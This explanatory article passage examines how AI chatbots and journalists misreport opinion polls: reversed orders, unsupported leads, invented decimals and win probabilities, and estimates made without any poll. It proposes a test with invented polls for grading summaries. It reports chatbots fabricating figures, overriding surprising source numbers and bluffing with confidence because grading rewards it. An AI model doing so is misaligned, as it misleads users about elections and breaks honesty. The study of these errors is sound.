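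Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also put ranges around ranks by simulation. A computer draws many plausible sets of true scores, ranks each set and reports the range that covers 95% of an item's ranks. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) showed that when there are more than two items and some are tied or nearly tied, ranges from resampling methods like this can contain the true rank less often than they should. Poll readers most need the range to be right when parties are close. The 58% comes from similar reasoning, so it is a sensible degree of belief for someone with no prior view, but polls like this one won't necessarily get the order right 58% of the time.

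Mogstad and colleagues propose calculating an item's possible ranks from the gaps between it and the other items. One of their examples ranks five American areas by how far children there rise above their parents' incomes. Linton comes first, followed by Gordon, Trenton, Jordan and Albany. To find Trenton's possible ranks, they calculate the gap between Trenton and each of the other four, with margins of error wide enough that all four ranges contain the true gaps at once 95% of the time. Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below it, but Gordon and Jordan could each be above or below it, so Trenton could be second, third or fourth.

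The same steps put A and B each in first or second place and C and D each in third or fourth. Four parties can finish in 24 orders, and the invented poll rules out 20 of them, but it doesn't show whether A or B is winning.

A small sample can still settle a rank if the shares are far enough apart. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the method to the 2019 Australian Election Study, which asked people which party they usually identify with. In Greater Melbourne, 234 respondents were enough to place the Greens fourth among seven answers with 95% confidence. In the seven least populous areas, the samples were so small that most answers could have held almost any rank.

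*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (2016) proved that, for a broad class of statistical models, a single test comparing the top result with the second is enough if you only want to state who is first. The test doesn't need to be stricter to account for choosing the winner after seeing the results. In the invented poll, A's 2-point lead is smaller than its margin of 5.0, so the poll doesn't establish that A is first.

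### Reversing the published order

The most obvious ordering error is to reverse the order the pollster published, as Bing Chat sometimes did in 2023. When both shares come from the same table, the cause is unlikely to be that the model can't tell which is larger. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy.

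Models sometimes made mistakes when comparing numbers written in different notations. When one number was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and made more mistakes when the numbers were close. Seven smaller open models scored between 50% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Polls don't use scientific notation, but a news story might give one party "a third" of the vote and another 32%. No one seems to have tested models on comparisons like that.

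Some models have also judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, traces this to how a model splits text into pieces before processing it. The digits after the decimal point can become the pieces "11" and "9", and 11 is larger. A chatbot could make this mistake when comparing an aggregator's average of 9.11% with a single poll's 9.9%, though pollsters seldom publish two decimals.

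The position of a number in the question can matter more than its size. In the mixed-notation test, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Mistral's internal activity, it identified the larger number 96% of the time. Mistral's own answers were right only 50% of the time, so they didn't reflect information the model had. Extra training on such questions raised the average accuracy of the seven small models from 57% to 92%. Both models that favoured the second number are old and small, and they had seen just one worked example, so their results are little evidence of how often current chatbots make this error.

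The names attached to the figures can also affect accuracy. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) gave models a set of outcomes with a count for each and asked which was the most frequent. Accuracy shifted noticeably when the same labels and counts were paired differently. This seems the most relevant result for polls, because party names carry far more associations than most labels, and a model's training data may have repeatedly described one party as the usual leader. Smaller models also became less accurate as the number of outcomes grew. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 59% to 21%, while the larger models held steady.

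A poll page also contains dates, sample sizes, old results and subgroup figures that have nothing to do with who is ahead. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of maths problems found that adding irrelevant numbers cut some models' performance by up to 65%. Today's leading models are much better at mathematics and will probably read a clean table of four parties correctly nearly every time. They are more likely to reverse the order of two parties when the figures are scattered through a long page.

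### Firm orders and overtakings

Better arithmetic won't stop a model from reporting a lead that the poll doesn't establish. A model can correctly identify 34 as larger than 32 and, on that basis alone, declare A the leader. The tests of number comparison have only two possible answers, but a question about a close poll has a third, that the data don't show a clear leader.

We have no count of such announcements for polls. The closest evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors and compares the results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) rechecked 336 tests that were listed with a winner in a published catalogue. In 148 of them (44%), the difference wasn't statistically significant, and another 36 lacked the figures needed to check.

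People named those winners, so the 44% isn't an error rate for models, but it does suggest that models learn from a lot of text that calls a small difference a win. The evidence for the typical non-significant winner was still stronger than the evidence for party A's lead. The median p-value for those winners was 0.13, compared with 0.44 for A's lead. With no prior view, a p-value of 0.13 means about a 93% chance that the declared winner was truly better.

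*The Judge Knows When It Knows* also asked a model to predict the winners. The model agreed with the catalogue more often when the result was not significant than when it was, and its agreement on the significant results was indistinguishable from chance. The paper's explanation is that the catalogue's editors and the model share folk wisdom about which web pages should win. If something similar happens with polls, a model given a close result would tend to name the party that people expected to lead. This is a guess, which researchers could test by swapping the party names.

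The claim that A has overtaken B is true only if both polls have the parties in the right order. Counting only sampling error, each order is about 78% likely to be right, so the chance that A really overtook B is about 61% if you treat the two dates as unrelated. The chance is lower if opinion moves slowly, because the same party was then probably ahead both times.

League tables have the same weakness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could separate a few of the best schools from a few of the worst when they averaged two years of results from one local education authority, but they couldn't separate any schools by their change from one year to the next. Other researchers found the same for trends of up to five years.

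Models can also get the direction of a change wrong. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test of how well models calculate company figures, Mistral 7B reported a 9.44% fall, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, as a 6.83% rise. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got more answers right, but whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign. In the invented poll, the same error would turn B's 1-point fall into a 1-point rise. A chatbot can avoid the problem by running the calculation as code, which was exact in every case.

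### Five kinds of invented precision

Models can misreport numbers without changing the order of the results. The table gives an example of each kind of error, using the invented poll.

| Error | What the source contains | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied figure | A 34% | "Party A is on 36%." |
| Added decimal | A 34% | "Party A is on 34.2%." |
| Rounded phrase turned into an exact number | "About a third of voters back A" | "Party A is on 33.3%." |
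| Home-made average of unlike polls | A 34% among 1,000 voters, and A 29% among 3,000 adults in an opt-in poll | "Party A is polling at 31.5%." |
| Win probability derived from a lead | A 34%, B 32% | "Party A has a 78% chance of winning." |

An added decimal looks harmless because it barely changes the figure. But in a poll of 1,000 people, 0.1 points is one respondent.

Turning a phrase into a number is worse when the number is also attached to the wrong event. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) gives the example of a news article about an Indonesian volcano. The article mentioned that "more than a dozen people" had died in a 2014 eruption, but an automatic summary reported that the new eruption had killed "at least 11 people". A chatbot makes the same kind of mistake if it attaches a figure from the previous poll to the latest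 one.

The 31.5% in the table is a correct average of 34 and 29, and Bing Chat may have produced its figures for Bavaria this way. But the two polls covered different populations and recruited people differently, so the average isn't an estimate for any population. Neither is the 30.3% that results from weighting the polls by the number of interviews. A chatbot can reasonably average comparable polls, but it has to name them and make clear that it did the averaging, or readers will think that a pollster or an aggregator published the number.

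A win probability depends on information that isn't in the poll. Suppose the gap between A and B typically moves by 5 points, in either direction, before election day. Adding that uncertainty to the sampling error lowers A's chance of finishing first from 78% to about 64%. The 5 points is an assumption here, but forecasters estimate such movements from past elections.

Automatic checks for wrong numbers would miss several of these errors. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose one of the more careful checks, which accepts a number in a summary if it matches the source exactly, comes within 5% of it or follows from it by arithmetic. The 5% margin is meant to allow for rounding, but for the invented poll it would accept a summary with A on 33% and B on 33.5%, which reverses the order. The arithmetic rule could also accept the home-made average, because 31.5 is the mean of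 34 and 29. These allowances make sense for company accounts, where someone can add two quarters to get a half-year total, but they are too loose for a close poll.

### How often do summaries get numbers wrong?

Early summarising systems invented numbers. Zhao and colleagues describe an article about a phone scam in which one victim had lost 5,000. In the summary, hundreds of customers had lost more than 100,000. They also cite earlier studies that found factual errors in 25% to 30% of summaries, but those rates cover every kind of error, including wrong names.

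The training data was probably part of the cause. The systems learned from BBC articles, using each article's opening sentence as the reference summary of the rest. About 55% of the examples contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the summaries in the test set had a quantity that also appeared in the article. A system trained on these examples would learn that good summaries often contain numbers missing from the article. Zhao and colleagues focused on quantities partly because readers might not notice a wrong one unless it was far off.

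Recent studies don't give a separate error rate for numbers either, so they provide only a rough idea of the risk. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots factual questions about recent news over 14 days. They were right 88% of the time overall, and the best were right about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash got roughly one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 one in seven.

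Models can still introduce errors when they work from documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents contained something the documents didn't support. Google's NotebookLM, which is built for such questions, gave 2 such answers out of 15, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. With only 40 answers, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, even if the answers were independent. The errors also clustered, with an average of four in each faulty Gemini answer, so one wrong poll figure is a good reason to check the others.

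*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, that most sentences in the summaries are accurate. The researchers had GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and check each one against the article. Its labels agreed with human labels on 94% of the 880 sentences they rechecked. That agreement is high enough to support the finding, but too low to measure an error that occurs in, say, 1% of sentences. Like any comparison with the source, the method also misses errors in the article itself.

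Models relay a figure much more accurately when they are given it than when they have to recall it. *FinVeriQA* tested Mistral 7B on the current share prices of ten companies. Without data, its answers were off by 210% on average, and none was within 5% of the real price. With the live prices in the prompt, all ten answers were exact. The test was tiny, and copying one number from a short prompt is easier than finding it on a long page. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot should look up a poll every time, even if it probably saw the poll in training.

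*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) attributes wrong numbers in financial summaries to weak links to the source and rules out poor arithmetic as the main cause. That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The study's better model got within 1% of the correct answer in only 32% of 50 calculations, so poor arithmetic could still be the main cause.

Even when given the right figure, a model may replace it with one that seems more plausible. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dosage in a model's source text, and the model sometimes "corrected" it. With polls, this would put the most surprising results at the greatest risk. If a party that has been on 10% for years jumps to 17%, a model might treat the 17 as a typo. No one seems to have tested this with polls, though it would be easy.

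### Estimates without a poll

A chatbot can also produce a percentage when it has no poll, for example if someone asks what share of Americans support a new law before any pollster has asked about it. Several studies from 2026 compared such estimates with real polls. They openly asked models for predictions, so they measure how far off the estimates are, but not how often chatbots present such estimates as poll results.

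The errors can be large even for famous people. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* compared estimates from nine model set-ups with five real polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign. In the polls, opinion of Kamala Harris was close to evenly split, but all nine set-ups overestimated the share who viewed her favourably. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points too high, and the estimates from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were above 80%. Web access didn't consistently help. The models were predicting exit polls, and the real polls came from earlier in the campaign, but that difference can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

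Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built profiles of 1,000 simulated Americans from census records and survey data, gave GPT-5.4 each profile, and asked how likely that person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The results differed from real surveys by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the 2026 midterms and 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump, which is about as much error as a real poll of 1,000 people would have. But the average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and it was 12.8 points on a question about events in Venezuela that happened after the model's training.

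Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people and so benefits from this conclusion. But it also reported the questions on which the simulation did well. The simulation plausibly did well on Trump's approval because pollsters have asked about it thousands of times, so the model had plenty of published results to learn from.

An estimate can also get the order wrong. In an earlier experiment by Morris and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini predicted answers to a question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes. It predicted that the less popular option would lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. A user would have had no published table to check the estimate against.

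When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The usual formula would give a poll of 5,000 people a margin of error of 1.4 points, so attaching that margin to the simulated results would make them look several times more accurate than they were.

Most chatbot users would get an estimate by asking for a percentage, which works better than simulating respondents one at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They split the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. Asking directly for the percentages came closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated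 individuals were far too alike. However, the survey came out seven months before the end of the model's training data. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the model had seen results for these groups, but they can't rule it out.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calculates how many real observations a standard statistical method needs to predict as well as a model does. To match the model on whether someone owns their home, the method needed at least 590 observations. For another outcome, the study could establish only that it needed at least 17. You can't use either number as the sample size in the formula for a poll's margin of error, because the study measured predictions about individuals, not a percentage for the whole population. The range does show that you can't infer much about how well a model will do on one question from how well it did on another.

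A poll records how particular people answered a particular question on particular days. A model's estimate has no respondents, dates or question wording, so a reader can't check it and no margin of sampling error applies to it. It is also most accurate on questions that pollsters already ask often, where an estimate isn't needed. If it draws on old polls from the training data, a reader who treats it as a new poll will count the old ones twice. It also can't reflect changes in opinion since training ended, which are often why people look for a new poll.

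Labelling the figure as a prediction helps, but the label is easy to lose. On 23 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably. The answer described this as "a potential prediction" based on "current polling trends", but named no polls. If someone copied only the percentages, they would look just like a poll result.

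## Are the models' errors the same as the journalists'?

A chatbot can produce a percentage that comes from no poll, which reporters almost never do. The other errors look alike in both, but researchers have counted them in news stories and mostly just inferred that models make them. Nobody seems to have given reporters and chatbots the same polls and compared their mistakes.

In the table, "by analogy" means that researchers measured the error on other material, such as medical papers. The evidence on journalists is direct in every row except the one on wrong figures, which studies of news coverage have hardly examined.

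| Failure | Journalists | Models | Evidence on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted margin of error | Larsen and Fazekas found no mention of uncertainty in 86% of Danish articles | Often drop or harden hedges when summarising science and medicine | By analogy |
| Chance movement reported as change | Louwerse and van Dijk judged 65% of Dutch claims about change unjustified | Bing Chat reported a fall when support had risen, but there is no count | Missing, apart from single cases |
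| Firm order from a close result | Louwerse and van Dijk judged 43% of Dutch comparisons between parties unjustified | No count | Missing |
| Wrong or over-exact figure | Hardly studied | Bing Chat got 3 of 12 answers on Bavarian polls right in 2023 | Direct, but small and old |
| Unvetted pollster | The *New York Times* cited about 15 Wedgewood polls | Innovating for the Public Good found 869 answers quoting Wedgewood | Direct |
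| Selection of striking polls | Larsen and Fazekas estimated 65% more articles for volatile polls than for stable ones | No test of whether chatbots favour them | Missing |

Wedgewood's fake polls are the only case where the same material misled both journalists and models. Even there, you can't compare 15 polls cited by a newspaper with 869 chatbot answers, because an article may have thousands of readers while a chatbot answer usually has one.

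### Do models learn the habit from news stories?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a very large collection of text. The result, called a base model, continues a text in whatever way is likely for text of that kind. If most poll stories report a change and omit the margin of error, the model will probably continue "A new poll shows" with a change and no margin of error. A base model that imitated the Danish articles perfectly would leave out uncertainty 86% of the time.

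The hypothesis that models inherit errors from human writing has some support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite several studies in which models repeated errors from their training data. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralise from scientists, who often overgeneralise themselves.

Models may also learn which polls matter from how often the news repeats them. In May 2012, a Danish poll put the Social Democrats, the prime minister's party, at a record low of 16.9%. Larsen and Fazekas found 131 articles about it, while 41 other polls got one article each. Larsen cautions in *FiveThirtyEight on opinion polls in the media* that the polls reported in the media don't look fundamentally different from all polls. But that comparison counts each poll once, whereas a model trained on the articles would process the 16.9%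 figure many times.

Comparisons of models before and after further training provide the best evidence that models don't inherit all their errors from journalists. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 to answer multiple-choice questions and signal how certain they were. The base models used more hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") than expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). The pattern reversed in the versions that developers had trained further on human feedback, so text from the internet doesn't seem to teach models to sound certain in general.

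The scientific literature in models' training data probably doesn't explain why some models broaden conclusions far more often than others. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries of 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusion in 71 cases and narrowed it in 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened it in 14 and narrowed it in 3. Companies don't publish their full training data, but most of them probably use much the same literature.

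Neither result rules out the possibility that models inherited their errors in reporting polls from journalists. A base model could hedge about computer security, one of the subjects Zhou and colleagues used, and still write about polls the way newspapers do.

A chatbot can also pass on a journalist's error from a story it has read, even if it hasn't learned to make that error itself. Gardner reports that local and national news outlets made up about 28% of the citations in chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms. If a chatbot says that A has overtaken B, it may have misjudged the poll or accurately repeated a headline.

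An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train three copies of one base model a little further, the first on published news stories about polls, the second on the same stories rewritten to give margins and remove unsupported claims, and the third on news about other subjects. They would then give each copy the same invented polls and ask for a short report. The polls would be bare tables with the sample size, so the prompt would contain no news wording to copy.

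If the first copy omits margins and announces doubtful leads more often than the second, a model can learn the habit from news text. The third copy would help show how much of the difference arises because the published stories make the model worse and how much because the rewritten ones make it better. The researchers could then give all three the same training on human feedback and repeat the test, since a habit that disappears at that stage wouldn't explain the errors of finished chatbots. They would need about 390 answers per copy, each about a different poll, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 50% and 60%.

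### What does later training reward?

Kalai and colleagues blame much of models' overconfidence on the way developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of guessing correctly scores p on average by guessing and 0 by admitting doubt, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

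Suppose a test asks who is really ahead in the invented poll, and the answer key contains one party's name. Naming A scores 0.78 points on average, while answering "the poll can't settle it" scores nothing. Naming A would still score higher on average if its chance of being ahead were 51%.

The same scoring encourages invented precision. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". Similarly, if a model only partly recalls a poll, "34%" might match the answer key where "about a third" might not. They also predict more errors on facts that occur once in the training data, so polls that appeared in only one article would be especially hard to recall.

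Right-or-wrong grading explains errors less well when the poll is in the model's input. The model then doesn't have to guess the figures, and a grader would give "A 34%, B 32%" full marks with or without the margin of error, so the grading gives no incentive to include or omit it. If the answer key were "too close to call", the same grading would favour the careful answer. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains guessed figures and firm orderings better than it explains missing margins.

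Human preferences could explain the missing margins. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged answers.

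The human choices behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. People seem to have preferred plain statements, which is a problem for polls because a plain statement like "Party A is on 34%" leaves out the uncertainty.

Readers also take plain statements as confident ones. In another part of the study, 25 Americans decided whether to rely on an AI system's answers to trivia questions or look them up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers introduced with expressions of certainty. A chatbot that reports two percentages without a margin of error can therefore make a lead seem certain even without expressing confidence.

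The bias against hedging persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the top model in a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

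Several of the newer reward models also penalised length, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The long answers averaged 477 words and the short ones 171, so one extra line about the margin might not matter much. Still, training with such a model gives a chatbot two incentives to leave out a caveat.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two explanations, grading and human preference, which fit together well. But it relies on earlier research for both, so it adds little independent evidence.

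Neither explanation has been tested on a poll's own uncertainty. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the model's doubt about its answer, while "the margin of error is 3.1 points" is a fact about the poll, and a reward model might score it as useful detail. Readers in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues lost trust mainly when uncertainty was expressed in words, which is a small reason to expect numerical margins to fare better. The pressure also doesn't always make models sound more certain. In tests by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain more often than it made them sound more certain.

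### What is different about a chatbot?

News value, the usual explanation for journalists' errors, applies to chatbots only indirectly. A chatbot doesn't have to choose which polls to cover, because the user has already chosen the subject. But users may ask about a poll because they have just seen a headline about it, in which case journalists' choices determined which poll the chatbot reports, even if it reports the poll perfectly.

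Journalists also leave out uncertainty because it is hard to show. Participants in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) worried that uncertainty bands around several parties' trend lines would make a chart too dense, especially for the smaller parties. They weighed this against the risk that trend lines alone can suggest more accuracy than the polls have. A chatbot can put the margin in a sentence, and a user who wants more detail can ask for it.

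However, a chatbot's source may not include the margin of error. Most of the answers that repeated Wedgewood's figures cited aggregators' polling tables, and such tables may list only the shares, the dates and the sample size. A chatbot working from one has to calculate the margin, whereas a reporter can copy it from the pollster's release.

A current model can calculate the margin of error on a lead in seconds, but it would have to be told or trained to do so. It would also need to know that the sample was random, because applying the same formula to an opt-in poll would produce the kind of invented precision that careful reporters avoid.

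Chatbots' errors are also more uniform. Newspapers copy one another, but they employ different reporters, some of whom will read a poll correctly. Everyone who uses a particular chatbot gets answers from the same model or a few versions of it, so a tendency to ignore margins could affect thousands of answers about hundreds of polls. Users see those answers privately, so a rival or a pollster is less likely to point out the mistake.

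### Could models do better than newsrooms?

People have done better than models in direct comparisons so far, though none of these comparisons concerned polls. Medical experts overgeneralised less than models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, and journalists changed the certainty of scientific findings less often than models in Belem and colleagues' study.

Both comparisons set a high standard. Specialists wrote the medical summaries for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers or marketing departments might exaggerate more. Reporters who cover polls have a much weaker record. Only 14% of the Danish articles mentioned uncertainty, so a chatbot that mentioned it in 20% of its answers would do better on that measure.

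There is also evidence that summarising doesn't have to broaden a claim. Across 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened the conclusion in 10 and narrowed it in 13. If a 2023 model could avoid consistently broadening claims, a current one can probably learn to keep a margin of error. It could also test every lead and change before describing it, which few reporters have the time or training to do. A chatbot instructed to do this would probably already report a clean, random-sample poll better than the average news story. It is unknown whether chatbots do as well when someone just asks who is ahead.

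Newsrooms have a clearer advantage over models in deciding which pollsters to trust. In August 2026 the person behind the fake pollster Median Strategies admitted making up polls of the Los Angeles mayor's race and the governor's races in Wisconsin and Nevada. AAPOR (2026) said at least one news outlet, some aggregators and a candidate had shared the fabricated results. But the *New York Times* had kept the polls out of its coverage and poll trackers because they didn't meet its basic standards, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026).

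The *Times* also left out a Florida poll whose pollster admitted switching some respondents' choices to another candidate. The pollster did this because the first results "did not align with our read of the race". No calculation from the published shares could have revealed the change. A newsroom can hold a poll back while it questions the pollster, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so the chatbot has to rely on checks others have already made.

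## How could the guidelines be turned into a test for models?

The reporters' guidelines could supply much of the marking scheme for a test of how well chatbots relay polls. A program can check some of the rules exactly, others need a judge, and a few don't apply to chatbots.

### Which rules can a program check?

The easiest rules to check require facts that are already in the source, such as the poll's dates, sample size and sponsor. A program can look for these in the model's answer and compare them with the original. It can also search for wording that the guidelines prohibit. For example, AAPOR tells journalists not to say that a candidate is winning a race. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the BBC's 2016 referendum rules ruled out both "proves" and "shows".

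Rules about leads and changes require a calculation. A table of results doesn't contain the word "ahead", so the program has to work out whether the shares and the sample size justify it.

Rules on context mostly need judgement, and two careful people could disagree about how to apply them. For example, AAPOR wants journalists to check that a question giving a reason for one answer also gives a reason for the other, and to consider whether a recent event affected the replies.

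| Rule for reporters | How to check a model's answer |
|---|---|
| Give the dates, sample size, sponsor and undecided share | Match against the source |
| Don't say that a candidate is winning | Search for the wording |
| Word a lead according to its size | Calculate from the shares and the sample size |
| Don't report chance movement as change | Calculate from both polls |
| Leave out subgroups of fewer than 100 people | Compare the subgroup's size with the limit |
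| Check that the question was balanced | Judge |
| Compare the result with other polls | Judge which polls are comparable |
| Don't make the poll the headline | Doesn't apply |

The rules on prominence don't carry over to models. AP's ban on poll headlines and the BBC's limits on leading a bulletin with a poll depend on an editor choosing what everyone sees, and so does the BBC's silence about the referendum from 00.30 until the polls closed at 22.00. But the BBC's rule that on-screen graphics must show the margin of error would make sense for a chatbot that draws a chart.

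The BBC also told its journalists not to rely solely on the interpretation of whoever commissioned a poll. That rule does apply to chatbots, since they may be working from a press release.

### Building the test

A program could write short reports of invented polls. Each poll has a random sample of 1,000 voters, so one percentage point is exactly ten people and the percentages need no rounding. Party A's lead over party B takes every whole value from 0 to 8 points, plus 10. Their combined share is 66% when the lead is even and 67% when it is odd, so that each party's share is a whole number. Keeping the total nearly constant holds the margin of error on the lead at about 5 points in every poll. Because the polls are invented, the model can't have seen them in training, and the tester knows every correct figure.

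The tester writes up each lead for ten made-up elections, which gives 100 reports, and then asks the model for four summaries of each report, 400 in total. The first answers "Who is ahead?" in one sentence, the second and third have limits of 50 and 150 words, and the fourth has no limit. Comparing the four lengths would show whether the model drops the margin of error when space is short, as the research on other material suggests.

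The tester records whether each summary describes A as "ahead" of B, "slightly ahead" or "about even", or just gives the shares. Guidelines differ on some leads, so the fairest approach is to accept any wording that fits either AP's three steps or the exact margin of error on the lead. The table applies this rule to five of the leads.

| A's lead | Probability that A is ahead | Wording to accept |
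|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | "tied", "about even" |
| 2 points | 78% | "about even" |
| 4 points | 94% | "about even", "slightly ahead" |
| 6 points | 99% | "slightly ahead", "ahead" |
| 8 points | over 99% | "ahead" |

A good model's wording should get stronger gradually as the lead grows. If it changes abruptly, the point of change suggests which rule the model is using. A jump from "about even" to "ahead" between 3 and 4 points would mean the model is comparing the lead with the published margin of 3.1, a classic mistake among journalists. A jump between 5 and 6 points fits the exact margin on the lead, and a jump between 6 and 7 fits the doubled margin. A model that uses "ahead" for every lead above zero is only checking which number is larger. If the output is always "about even", it will be wrong at 8 and 10 points, even though it would look careful on close polls.

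A model that chose its phrases at random, in the right proportions, could also produce a smooth curve. To rule this out, the tester should give the model some of the reports several times and check that its answers to each one agree.

The model might also have learned to treat a 4-point lead as small regardless of the sample size. To check this, a second set of reports could keep the shares and the 4-point lead the same while varying the number of interviews from 500 to 4,000. The probability that A is ahead then rises from 86% to over 99%, so the model's wording should get stronger.

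### Swapped names, missing margins and bad headlines

To detect partisan bias, the tester can write each report twice with real party names, changing only which party has which result. In one version the Democrats have 34% and the Republicans 32%, and in the other these figures are swapped. If "ahead" appears in a model's output more often for the Democrats' 2-point leads than for the Republicans', the model is treating the parties differently.

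Anthropic and OpenAI already test for political bias in a similar way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making a request from opposing political perspectives. A grader model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged other views and whether the model had refused. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) worded questions on 100 topics in five ways, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged", and scored five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage.

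Neither company measured how accurately its models relay polls. OpenAI also excluded web search, which is how a chatbot would usually find a new poll. Swapped polls would be easier to grade than political essays because both versions have the same correct wording.

A difference between the two versions might not be partisan, since the model may just favour whoever usually leads. Repeating the test with invented names would remove any expectation about who leads, and running identical reports several times would show how much the wording varies by chance.

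The tester can judge the size of any bias with the margin-of-error formula for a lead between two parties. Suppose that in 400 pairs, a model uses stronger wording for the Democrats 12% of the time, stronger wording for the Republicans 8% of the time and equal wording otherwise. The 4-point difference has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it isn't clear evidence of bias.

Another set of reports would leave out the margin of error to test whether the model makes one up. The model may calculate a margin if the sample was random and the report gives its size, provided it says that it did so. If the sample was opt-in, or the report doesn't give a sample size, any margin the model gives is invented.

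Finally, half of the reports could carry a headline that misreads the poll, such as "Party A surges ahead". If the model announces more doubtful leads with the headline than without it, it is repeating someone else's interpretation instead of relying on the figures. This comparison would help separate the model's own errors from those it picks up from the news.

### Scoring the three distortions

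Each distortion should have its own score, running from 0% (best) to 100%:

- **Omitted uncertainty** is the percentage of summaries that neither give the margin of error nor explain in words that the gap is too small to settle the order. It should be broken down by lead, because leaving out the margin on a 10-point lead misleads nobody about who is ahead.
- **Unsupported ordering** is the percentage of summaries with at least one claim about a lead or a change that the calculation doesn't support, or that reverses the published order. The tester should count separately how often the model calls a clear lead "about even".
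- **Invented precision** is the percentage of summaries with at least one figure, or degree of exactness, that is neither in the source nor the result of a valid calculation from it.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) may offer the closest existing scheme, which checks summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of error. These include wrong numbers, omitted qualifiers and over-generalisation, but not unsupported rankings.

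Suppose a report of the invented poll adds that the interviews took place on 3–5 March. One model writes, "Party A has surged past party B and now leads by 34.2% to 32%. It has a 78% chance of winning the election." Another writes, "In a poll of 1,000 voters on 3–5 March, parties A and B were about even, on 34% and 32%. The gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, and 11% were undecided."

| Criterion | Checked by | First summary | Second summary |
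|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how uncertain the gap is | Matching | No | Yes, 5 points |
| Gives the undecided share | Matching | No | Yes, 11% |
| Gives the dates and sample size | Matching | No | Yes |
| Words the lead correctly | Calculation | No, "leads" | Yes, "about even" |
| Makes no unsupported claim of change | Calculation | No, "surged past" | Yes |
| Uses only figures the source supports | Both | No, 34.2% and 78% | Yes |

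The first summary has all three distortions, and the second has none. The missing dates and undecided share are worth recording, but they don't affect the omission score, because nearly every one-sentence answer would fail if they did. "Parties A and B are about even, on 34% and 32%" is only eleven words long and passes on all three scores.

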